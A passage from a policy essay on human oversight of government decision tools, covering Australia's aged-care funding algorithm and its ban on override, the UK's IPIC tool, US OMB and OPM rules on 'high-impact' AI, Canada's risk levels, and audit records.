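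A test before adoption also may not predict how officials behave later. Judges treated the same recommendations differently as an election approached. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of the Los Angeles chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot. Suppliers also replace their models, and agencies lose staff. An agency would have to repeat the test whenever the tool or the workload changed much. Under Green's approval process, this would be slow if each change needed another public review.

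The hardest disagreement is over tools that help on average even though people supervise them badly. The Los Angeles caseworkers were poor at spotting the chatbot's wrong suggestions, yet their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points when they used it. Someone who compares a new system with the present staff, as Coglianese does, would probably adopt the chatbot. Green's rule would not allow it, because the rule requires evidence both that decisions improve and that the oversight works. The average gain is a good reason to use the chatbot, but it doesn't help a client who gets a wrong answer to an easy question that an unaided caseworker would have got right. An agency that adopts such a tool shouldn't tell that client that a human will catch its mistakes.

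## Whether the official must be able to override the tool

If officials often make results worse when they depart from a tool, a government may decide to forbid them from departing from it. Australia has done this for home care. Since its Support at Home programme began on 1 November 2025, an algorithm in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) has set how much funding an older person can get for help at home, and the people handling the case are not allowed to change the result. An official still issues each decision, so the dispute is about whether someone who is not allowed to override the tool is deciding anything, and whether that matters if the result is fair.

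The IAT is much simpler than the language models the Home Office uses. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the IAT's algorithm as rules-based.

### From the interview to the funding level

An assessor goes through the questionnaire with the older person and records the answers. Under the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), the assessor can use an online portal, an app that uploads the answers later, or a paper form. The assessor can also use any of 11 standard clinical tests. The assessor must use professional judgement to decide which tests a person needs and how to record a vague or proud answer about washing and dressing.

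The algorithm then works in three layers, according to emails and staff guidance that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The first layer covers what the person can and cannot do, and the second covers how far other help already meets their needs. The third covers "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and help. The result is a funding level for ongoing home support, or a finding that the person is not eligible for any.

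A separate algorithm puts people who qualify for Support at Home into a priority category. The category can matter as much as the level. In June 2026, everyone classed as urgent received funding within a month, while people in the standard category waited seven to eight months, according to Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026).

The case then goes to an assessment delegate, the official who holds the legal power. The *Aged Care Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) treats assessment, approval and classification as separate steps. The delegate approves the person's access to services under section 65 and decides the level under section 78. A delegate who finds an error in the assessment can ask for a correction within 42 days.

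Neither the assessor nor the delegate may change the level the tool assigns. They may override the tool only to recommend a place in residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care. So an assessor who thinks level 3 is too low cannot move the person to level 4, but can make the more drastic change of recommending a nursing home, as long as they do not also recommend ongoing home support.

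The software has an override function that prompts the assessor to enter a reason. The department told its contracted assessment organisations that it would monitor overrides and raise any that broke the guidance as part of managing their contracts. It promised to be "supportive and educational" at first.

### How the department reconciled the ban with the law

In mid-October 2025, about two weeks before the programme began, officials settled "dot points on override". They acknowledged that delegates decide the funding levels, but added that delegates must follow the "criteria, methods or procedures prescribed by the rules". Those criteria are in section 81-10 of the *Aged Care Rules 2025*. In talking points for calls to assessment organisations, the department said this section "does not allow for an ongoing classification different to the IAT Outcome". On this account, delegates have the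 power to decide, but the only ongoing classification they can lawfully choose is the one the tool produces.

That is a respectable legal position. An official who works out a pension from a formula also has no choice about the result, and few people would want that official to be free to ignore the formula. The sample claim is different because its statute says the agency "may" pay, so an instruction never to depart from the score would fetter the agency's discretion. If the aged care rules leave no discretion, there is nothing to fetter, and an override would amount to permission to set the law aside.

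The argument depends on what the rules prescribe. In a March speech, *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026), an opposition senator who sits on the committee that scrutinised the rules, complained that section 81-10 does not mention overriding assessments. But the objection is weak, since a rule that prescribes one result does not need to forbid all others explicitly.

In an internal email of 19 October, an official wrote that the rules set out the algorithm's first two layers, but that the regression equations behind the third "are not specified in the Rules". Regression equations are formulas that statisticians fit to past data. If the delegate must follow methods that the rules prescribe, it is not clear why an equation outside the rules should bind anyone. The department may have a good answer, but it withheld much of the email discussion, some of it under the exemption for legal advice. The Commonwealth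 Ombudsman later agreed that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the algorithm's result.

The law was also partly the government's choice. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that health officials told a Senate inquiry the decision to remove override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The rules that supposedly require the ban came later, so while they can explain why a delegate must obey the algorithm today, they do not justify the government's choice to write them that way.

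The department's prepared answers for staff address an objection that begins, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested reply is that the algorithm is based on data from more than 22,000 assessments, and that assessors still use their judgement when they complete the questionnaire. According to the same answers, assessors may not override the result for First Nations people but should consider using culturally appropriate tests. At the Senate inquiry, independent senator David Pocock asked what assessors were for if they could not override the algorithm. According to The Medical Republic's summary, the answer was that they were there to run it.

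Under the signature reading, the delegate would still have decided. Under the regulators' reading, the delegate would not have decided, because they have no authority to change the outcome. The influence reading would lead to the same conclusion, because the level follows the algorithm every time. A supporter of open authorisation might accept the scheme if the law stated plainly that a formula sets the level, but would object to guidance that presents the delegate as the person exercising the power.

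### The case for a fixed result

The department's best argument is equal treatment. Two people with the same needs should get the same help, whichever assessor they happen to see.

Concerns about funding strengthen the argument. AAP's *Minister backs aged-care automation likened to robodebt* reports that the government introduced the tool to distribute funding more equitably, after the old system wrongly allocated more than A$4 billion. Funded places are also limited, so giving one person more can lengthen the wait of someone the assessor does not see. Suppose a budget of A$30 million pays for 1,000 people at A$30,000 each. If assessors give 100 of them an extra A$10,000 each, the budget covers about 33 fewer people.

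But an algorithm guarantees the same result only for the same answers. If two assessors record the same person differently, the person's funding still depends on which assessor they see. A ban on override may make this worse, because an assessor who thinks a level is wrong can go back and describe the person as frailer. An override leaves a written reason that a manager can check, but an answer changed this way looks like any other.

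The evidence for the algorithm is also weaker than the figure of 22,000 assessments suggests. The assessments came from a three-month trial in 2023. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data, and in its report, which is among the released documents, the firm mainly considered whether the data could support a system running alongside funding assessments. The reviewers did not examine the model. They said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before it affected funding, and that the department's option of keeping a human in charge of the final decision was important to their opinion. Their review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove that person.

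They also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants took the trial's tests for incontinence and depression, probably because few met the criteria for them. Very few took the memory tests during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors that these tests were important. The shortage of memory tests is a reason to check how well the algorithm handles dementia, but it doesn't show that the algorithm handles it badly.

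Nobody outside the department seems to have made that kind of check before the launch. BD Times' *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports evidence to the Senate that an external organisation had examined the training data, but that no outside expert had audited the results. The department has since said that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm. More data can improve a formula, but someone still has to compare its results with an independent judgement of what people need to find out whether it gives them the right level.

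Some critics overstate the technical case against the tool. A commentary in Aged Care Insite argues that each of the 11 tests has an error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines the tests. If each test were right 95% of the time, all 11 would be right only 57% of the time. But assessors do not give everyone all 11 tests, and a mistake in one may not change the level. The commentary's stronger point is that no studies show how well such assessments predict the services people later need.

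### The inquiries and the override bill

Assessors had expected to keep their discretion, according to HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site. Lynda Henderson, a member of the working group that helped design the IAT, saw the finished system as a betrayal of the group's intentions. In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed the inquiry in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called human oversight, transparency and review essential.

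On 2 July, without waiting for the result, the Senate passed a bill to restore the power to override the tool, jointly sponsored by the opposition Coalition, the Greens and Pocock (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The Greens said the algorithm was leaving people with serious conditions such as motor neurone disease without even minimal support. Ageing Australia, an industry body, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Such examples show that the tool can fail people, but they can't be used to work out how often it does.

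The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believe the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority. As described, it would not let them correct an overestimate. This helps people who get too little, but it makes the government's worry about cost more serious, because no overrides would lower funding to offset those that raise it. Labor senator Anita Green objected that an "unfettered discretion" would risk undermining fairness and slowing access to care.

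Labor, which has a majority in the House of Representatives, moved in August to shut down debate there. The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, had meanwhile promised a different remedy. In *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, Egan (2026) attributed the promise to pressure from the Senate. Under the government's plan, the System Governor, the office in charge of the aged care system, could change a result in "extenuating circumstances".

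The Ombudsman published the findings on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reported the findings that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, one on explanation and review and the other on independent monitoring. The department's trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

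The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong, so the findings do not settle the complaint that the algorithm gives people too little. They do support the complaint that people cannot understand or correct a result.

The Ombudsman's main recommendation was a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. This would restore a real choice to the official whom the Act names as deciding the level. The Senate's bill would instead give the power to assessors, who have usually just met the claimant and are more likely to notice what the questionnaire missed. Delegates could use the power well only if assessors had a way to report their doubts.

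The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower plan, which it expects to start in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

In November a Senate committee again asked for an immediate change in the law to let assessors override the result. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) says the committee's interim report went further than the Ombudsman, finding that flawed scoring delays care and pushes people into hospital or residential care too early. Yesil, a doctor who writes about medical AI, adds that a power to override does not repair the scoring. That is right, and if assessors corrected only the cases they noticed, the department might feel less pressure to fix the rest. Recording the overrides would at least show the department where to look for faults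 in the scoring.

### A British tool that officials may reject

A system can also let officials disagree with the tool but make it easier to agree. The UK Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends which case an official should deal with next and what action to consider. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about IPIC through freedom of information requests.

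In November 2024, the Guardian reported on the training manuals for IPIC, a Home Office tool. According to the manuals, officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation about returning someone to their home country, but did not have to give a reason for accepting one. Privacy International feared that this would encourage rubber-stamping. The Home Office replied that IPIC was a rules-based tool for managing work, and that a caseworker considered every recommendation on its merits.

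That reply describes what caseworkers are supposed to do, and does not dispute that disagreeing takes more effort. A written reason lets a supervisor tell good overrides from bad ones, but acceptances need the same check. The Home Office could ask caseworkers for a sentence in both cases, naming the fact in the file that mattered most. If that took too long, it could ask for reasons in only a random sample of acceptances, so that caseworkers would not know in advance which acceptances they would have to explain.

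The same imbalance is stronger for the few overrides that Australia permits. An assessor must give a reason for each override, and the assessor's employer knows that the department monitors how often they happen. If Parliament restored assessors' power to override the tool but left this monitoring unchanged, they might seldom use that power.

### Whether a later review can replace override

The Australian government says that someone given the wrong level can ask for a review. The person, or a registered supporter, must ask the department in writing within 28 days of receiving the decision. A review has advantages over an override. The reviewer has not just spent an hour with a sympathetic claimant, and a small team can apply one standard to everybody, which protects the consistency the government wants.

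Reviews do change results. More than 1,000 people had asked for one by the time officials gave evidence to the Senate, as AAP reported. Aged Care Guide gives outcomes for 541 requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Reviewer confirmed the decision | 92 |
| Reviewer varied the decision or set it aside | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew the request | 215 |
| Applicant had no legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers thus changed 59% of the 224 decisions that they either confirmed or changed. As with the NDIS tribunal cases, this does not mean that most decisions are wrong. The withdrawals are harder to interpret, because some people may have obtained a new assessment while others may have given up.

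Reviewers most likely changed so many levels by correcting the answers and letting the algorithm produce a new level, so the high rate of change may only seem to contradict the department's view that the law allows one result. If the rules leave a delegate no choice, they presumably leave a reviewer none either. In that case, a review can help someone whose assessor forgot to record a fall, but not someone whose level is too low even though all the answers are accurate. The government's plan for a new law on exceptional circumstances supports this interpretation, because the law would hardly be needed if reviewers could already take those circumstances into account.

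A review also happens only if the older person asks for one. The assessor may know at once that a result is wrong, but the person may be ill or may not realise that someone with similar needs gets more help. According to the Ombudsman, public information did not explain how answers lead to results, so even a determined applicant could struggle to identify the mistake. The person may have to manage on too little help until it is corrected.

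Suppose 10,000 people go through the assessment and 500 get a level that is too low. If one in ten of those 500 asks for a review, and reviewers correct 60% of the levels they look at, 30 people get the right level and 470 do not. Now suppose instead that assessors can override the tool. They notice and correct half of the errors, or 250, but they also wrongly raise 3% of the 9,500 correct levels, or 285. Override produces more wrong results in total, 535 against 470, but it leaves fewer people with too little help, 250 against 470.

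Which system is better then depends on how bad it is to leave an older person without help, compared with making a payment that someone did not need. The department has good reason to worry about the 285, because their extra funding comes out of a limited budget. It could reduce that number by having a second person check each proposed increase, which would be much cheaper than checking all 10,000 cases. A better review system could help only those of the 470 who asked for a review.

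The route planned for January 2027 could fill part of this gap if assessors can use it themselves, before the decision goes out. How many people it helps will also depend on how narrowly the government defines exceptional circumstances. If the definition covers people whose circumstances the questionnaire does not capture, the System Governor could help them without reopening everyone's level. But if the algorithm underestimates the needs of people with a common condition such as dementia, their cases will not be exceptional and the route will not help them. Helping them would require a change to the algorithm or a general power to override it.

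## Who judges whether a tool is making decisions, and how outsiders can check

The agency that uses a tool usually also decides which rules apply to it. For example, the Home Office described IPIC as a tool for managing work. That description may be fair, but the Home Office had an interest in how IPIC was classified, and outsiders had little to check the description against.

The United States is the best place to see how agencies make these judgements. Its federal agencies must publish lists of the AI they use, and some also publish their reasons for keeping a tool out of the strictest category.

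### The American test

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set the current federal rules in an April 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). The memo defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as a person's civil rights, health, job prospects or access to government services. The Biden administration's 2024 policy had already used the phrase "a principal basis", as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

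An agency that uses high-impact AI has seven duties:

1. Test the AI before using it, in a way that reflects real conditions.
2. Complete a written impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review.
3. Monitor the AI for harmful effects.
4. Train the staff who use it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
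7. Invite feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. Small, temporary pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical operations.

OMB presumes that 15 categories of AI use are high-impact. They include deciding requests for benefits, detecting benefit fraud, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals, identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients, and hiring or disciplining federal staff. Translation is also on the list if it directly informs a decision.

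To rebut the presumption, an official sends the chief AI officer a written explanation of why the use does not meet the definition. The agency must publish a summary with its reasons, and the chief AI officer may reverse the decision at any time. OMB can ask for the explanation, but nobody outside the agency has to approve it.

The presumption also adds little to the definition of high-impact AI. It applies to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of the 15 categories, and the definition already requires most of that. An agency can therefore rebut the presumption by denying that the output is a principal basis. Human oversight alone doesn't exempt a tool, since OMB says AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". But an OMB footnote adds that AI may be part of a process in one of these categories without being a principal basis for the result.

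OMB's definition of AI leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people, so its AI policy would probably not have covered a scheme like Robodebt. The policy also gives the public no rights, so a claimant cannot sue an agency for misclassifying a tool.

### How the personnel office reads "principal basis"

The most detailed official reading of "principal basis" is in the Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (August 2026). OPM says AI output generally does not count as a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. It adds that human oversight alone does not take a tool out of the category, because the official's own review has to supply the justification for the decision.

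OPM applied this test to seven groups of uses:

| Use of AI in hiring | Usually not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job descriptions and announcements | An official reviews, revises and adopts the draft | The official adopts it without substantive, documented review |
| Drafting qualification requirements and interview questions | Officials validate them against the actual duties of the job | Nobody documents that validation before the agency uses them |
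| Checking applications against minimum requirements | An official reviews the whole application and decides from it | Officials in practice approve the output without reviewing the record |
| Suggesting whom to reject or refer, with reasons | The official records an independent conclusion that cites the application | The official's reasons merely restate the AI's |
| Scoring or ranking candidates | An official can trace each score to the agreed marking plan and the candidate's answers | Nobody can trace the scores, or the AI scores alone with no basis for review |
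| Checking a file for gaps before a job offer | Staff verify any problem against the source documents | The output influences a candidate's rating or ranking |
| Analysing completed hiring | No decision about a particular person depends on it | The agency reuses the results to decide about a person and a fresh assessment finds them a principal basis |

OPM thus describes how every use on its list, including scoring, can avoid the high-impact category. That fits its purpose of getting agencies to adopt AI and cutting the average time to hire to 80 days. But the conditions are demanding. For several uses, the official must consider the entire application and be able to reach the same result from the source documents alone. Reading 300 applications for a job at ten minutes each would take 50 hours. An agency may therefore save less time than it hoped, but if it skips the reading, its system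 is high-impact by OPM's own account.

This is close to the British and Dutch regulators' view that an official must really consider the case. OPM reads a test that sounds as if it measures the tool's influence as a test of where the justification comes from. But a tool can influence a decision even when the justification comes from elsewhere. Suppose an official sees a low match score, looks for a weakness in the application and finds a gap in the candidate's experience. The official rejects the candidate and cites the page that shows the gap. Another candidate with the same gap but a high score goes through, because the official was not looking for problems. Each file contains a sound justification, and only someone who compared the two would see how the score affected the outcomes.

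Still, OPM's version has a practical advantage, because a written justification is easier to examine than what influenced an official's thinking. OPM also tells agencies to look at what officials do "in practice", and its model form for rebutting the presumption requires an agency to reconsider if audits show that the reviews are not working as described. To take this seriously, an agency would have to keep good records. OPM asks for outputs that cite their source documents, accuracy checks on samples, and particular care with results that would remove someone from consideration.

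These are OPM's views on hiring, however, and not official rulings by OMB. Each agency still makes its own determination.

### What the agencies decided

The latest consolidated inventory covers 2025 and leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party count, lists 445 high-impact systems among 3,611, or about 12%. Agencies put another 110 in a separate category because they presumed the uses were high-impact but then determined they were not. They ruled out one system for about every four they classified as high-impact.

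Agencies differ widely in how many of their systems they call high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave that label to 215 of its 367 systems, while the Department of Health and Human Services, which reported the most systems of any agency, gave it to two of its 447. When Homeland Security published its own list in January 2026, it classed 51 active uses as high-impact and used the exemption for 46 others that it had presumed were high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

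One of those 46 is ELITE, a system from the technology company Palantir that US immigration officers use to find people. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* describes how language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, and how officers use those addresses to build enforcement leads. DHS reasoned that the outputs were "limited to normalized address data", that officers checked them, and that enforcement decisions were based on a full investigation.

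That is a reasonable argument about whom to arrest, since an address has little bearing on whether someone should be deported, but it is less convincing about where officers go. If the software picks out an old address and nobody notices, officers may arrive at the home of someone unconnected to the case. The argument then depends on how well officers check the addresses, and the entry contains no figures on that.

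Homeland Security classed another tool, *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, as not high-impact, without treating it as a presumed case. The department describes it as a language model that summarises tips from the public, so that analysts have an overview before they read the details. The Home Office's asylum summaries serve a similar purpose.

A second disputed exemption involves the Office of Refugee Resettlement, the part of the health department that looks after children who arrive in the country without their parents. It receives hundreds of forms a day raising concerns about the safety of children it has released to sponsors. In 2024 the department listed a tool that would review these forms and recommend which ones to deal with first, and labelled it "safety-impacting". According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, a very similar entry for 2025 covers extracting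 data from the forms and checking that they are complete, but does not mention prioritising them. The department decided that this use was not high-impact because it was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points".

If the department dropped the recommendations, the lower classification makes sense. But if staff sort the forms by the extracted data, an extraction error could still put an urgent form at the back of the queue. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions, so it is hard to know whether it changed the tool or only the tool's description.

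In July 2026, Homeland Security moved a border agency's identity tool for travellers out of the high-impact category without explanation and deleted what it had reported about the tool's safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The same update moved an airport security tool into the category.

These examples do not show that most agencies are evading the policy. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 entries between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Eight other uses gained the label. In more than half of the 32 downgrades, though, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

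An agency can also classify a system as high-impact and still not meet its duties. By AI Analytics' count, only 16 of the 445 high-impact systems have an established appeal process, and for 317 the agency gave no answer. These figures overstate the problem, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires answers about safeguards only for fully deployed systems, and more than half of all reported systems are still in development or pilots. But Brookings found that agencies had left out some of the required information for more than 85% of their deployed high-impact systems.

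### How Canada and Britain draw the line

Canada's test is broader. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, revised in 2025, covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker in an administrative decision. A tool that scores applications or recommends an answer can therefore fall under the Directive even if an official always decides. A department can't avoid the Directive just by arguing that the tool's output was only one of several considerations.

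The Directive then adjusts the duties to the risk. Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the results. The answers produce a score, which determines one of four levels:

| Level | Likely effects of the decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, brief and reversible | The system |
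| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

The questionnaire also gives credit for safeguards. A department that scores at least 80% of the available points for them can deduct 15% from its risk score. A system that scores 55% for risk would normally be at Level III, which starts just above 50%. With the deduction it falls to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The deduction can therefore let a department remove one of the most important safeguards, although rewarding good safeguards is sensible.

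Canadian departments still answer the questionnaire themselves, but the published answers give outsiders more to dispute than a two-sentence exemption does. The Directive does not settle what counts as a decision by a person. If whoever signs is considered to have decided, a department could meet the Level III requirement with an official who clicks "accept" after eight minutes.

Britain relies on departments to publish information about their tools. Central government departments must complete a record under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard for any tool that has a significant influence on a decision affecting the public, or that deals with the public directly. They must explain how the tool fits into the decision, what information it gives the official, what decisions and checks people carry out, what training they need and how someone can appeal. A department can answer these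 questions by describing its instructions to officials. It need not publish how often officials change a result or how long they spend on a case.

Many records were missing in the scheme's early years. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that the government had published only 33 records by January 2025, nearly a year after making them compulsory for departments. Departments have published more since. It is hard to say what share of tools the records cover, because that would require a complete list of the tools in use, which the records themselves are supposed to provide.

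### Whether agencies should classify their own tools

Agencies have a good argument for classifying their own tools. Whether an output is a principal basis for a decision depends on what officials do with it, and the agency knows that best. The same language model might correct spelling in one office and recommend refusals in another. A central reviewer would have to learn thousands of workflows, which would delay harmless tools. OMB wants officials at "the lowest appropriate level" to handle the risks, and regards many existing controls as bottlenecks.

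The argument is strongest for the thousands of systems that write code or search technical documents. It is weaker when an agency wants to exempt a use that the government presumes to be dangerous, because the agency then decides whether it has to do the testing, assessment and monitoring. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union complained to FedScoop that agencies do not publish their full analyses, so outsiders cannot check them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology asked whether the health department's reading of "principal basis" was faithful or opportunistic, noting that the department justified it in only two sentences.

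Agencies' past reports on their own AI use give some reason for doubt. GAO, Congress's audit office, examined 20 agencies' AI inventories for an earlier year and found that 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Under the Biden policy, Homeland Security classified some tools as not affecting rights because a human reviewed the output. Just Security objected that officials might still use the output in an investigation or prosecution, and pointed to automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much.

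In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, proposes the easier question of whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Agencies would also find this question harder to evade. But it would cover even a tool that sorts files by date, and seven duties would be excessive for that. A broad question works better with light duties, as in Australia's disclosure rule, or with Canada's graduated levels.

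A smaller change would address much of the conflict of interest. OMB already requires an independent reviewer for the impact assessment of a high-impact system, but not for a decision that a system presumed to be high-impact is not. OMB could require independent review of those decisions too, preferably by someone from another agency. The 2025 inventory had only 110 such decisions. If each took two days to review, one person could review them all in about a year (220 working days).

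### What would test the assurance

Even an honest classification describes only how an agency expects its officials to work. To check whether an official decided a particular case, an outsider needs evidence that the agency creates while the official is working on the case.

| Evidence | What an outsider could learn | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The exact output on the official's screen | Whether a mistake in the output reappears in the decision | Whether the official would have made the same mistake unaided |
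| Which documents the official opened, and for how long | Whether the official had time to read the decisive report | Whether the official read it with care |
| Changes the official made to the output | Which facts or suggestions the official rejected | Whether the changes were improvements |
| Reasons that cite particular pages | Whether the evidence supports the result | Whether these were the official's reasons or the tool's |
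| Notice to the applicant that the agency used a tool | That there is an output to ask for | How much the tool mattered |

Applicants first need the notice, and then the tool's output in their own case. The general descriptions in the American inventory and the British records cannot show an applicant that a summary left out a medical report.

Courts need the agency to keep the material, but Canada's immigration department did not keep it in the Chinook cases. Agencies should keep each output at least until the deadline for challenging the decision has passed.

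Software can also distort the record. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert 2026) describes a program that US disability examiners must use for first decisions on claims. The program takes them through a series of screens and produces a standard explanation, which later becomes a key part of what a court reviews. If the program has no place for a line of reasoning that the law allows, the explanation will leave it out, and a judge will have no reason to ask why. The Social Security Administration once changed the program so that examiners could no longer use a particular rule to direct a result, but did not amend the regulation.

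Talbert also cites a change to the risk assessment that immigration officers use when deciding whether to detain someone. The immigration agency removed the option of recommending release, and one study estimated that this cut releases by half. A log of each officer's clicks would not have revealed the problem, because it would not have recorded the removal of the option. Courts and auditors therefore also need a history of changes to the software, including the options it stopped offering. Talbert argues that some such changes should go through the public consultation that US law requires for new rules.

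Auditors can answer questions that can't be answered from a single file. They could check whether cases with similar evidence but different scores have different results, which would expose the problem with OPM's test. They should examine the outputs that officials accepted as well as those they changed, since override rates alone can mislead. They can also compare an agency's written exemption with its logs. If the agency exempted a tool because officials independently review every case, but the logs show that they seldom open the source documents, the exemption was wrong.

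Agencies have some fair objections to keeping these records. Detailed logs amount to surveillance of staff, and officials who know that a manager counts the minutes they spend on a document may leave it open while doing something else. An agency could reduce both problems by restricting the logs to auditors, reviewers and the courts, and by not using them to set individual targets. Some outputs contain information about other people or about how the agency detects fraud, so an applicant may have to accept a redacted version, though a court or auditor could still see the full one.

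In the sample claim, suppose the log shows that the official had the summary open for two minutes and the 40 pages of medical evidence open for 20 seconds, then sent the draft letter unchanged. The claimant would have strong evidence that nobody considered those pages. If the log instead showed that the official spent six minutes in the medical reports and rewrote the letter to address the specialist's findings, the agency would have better evidence for its assurance than the official's name.
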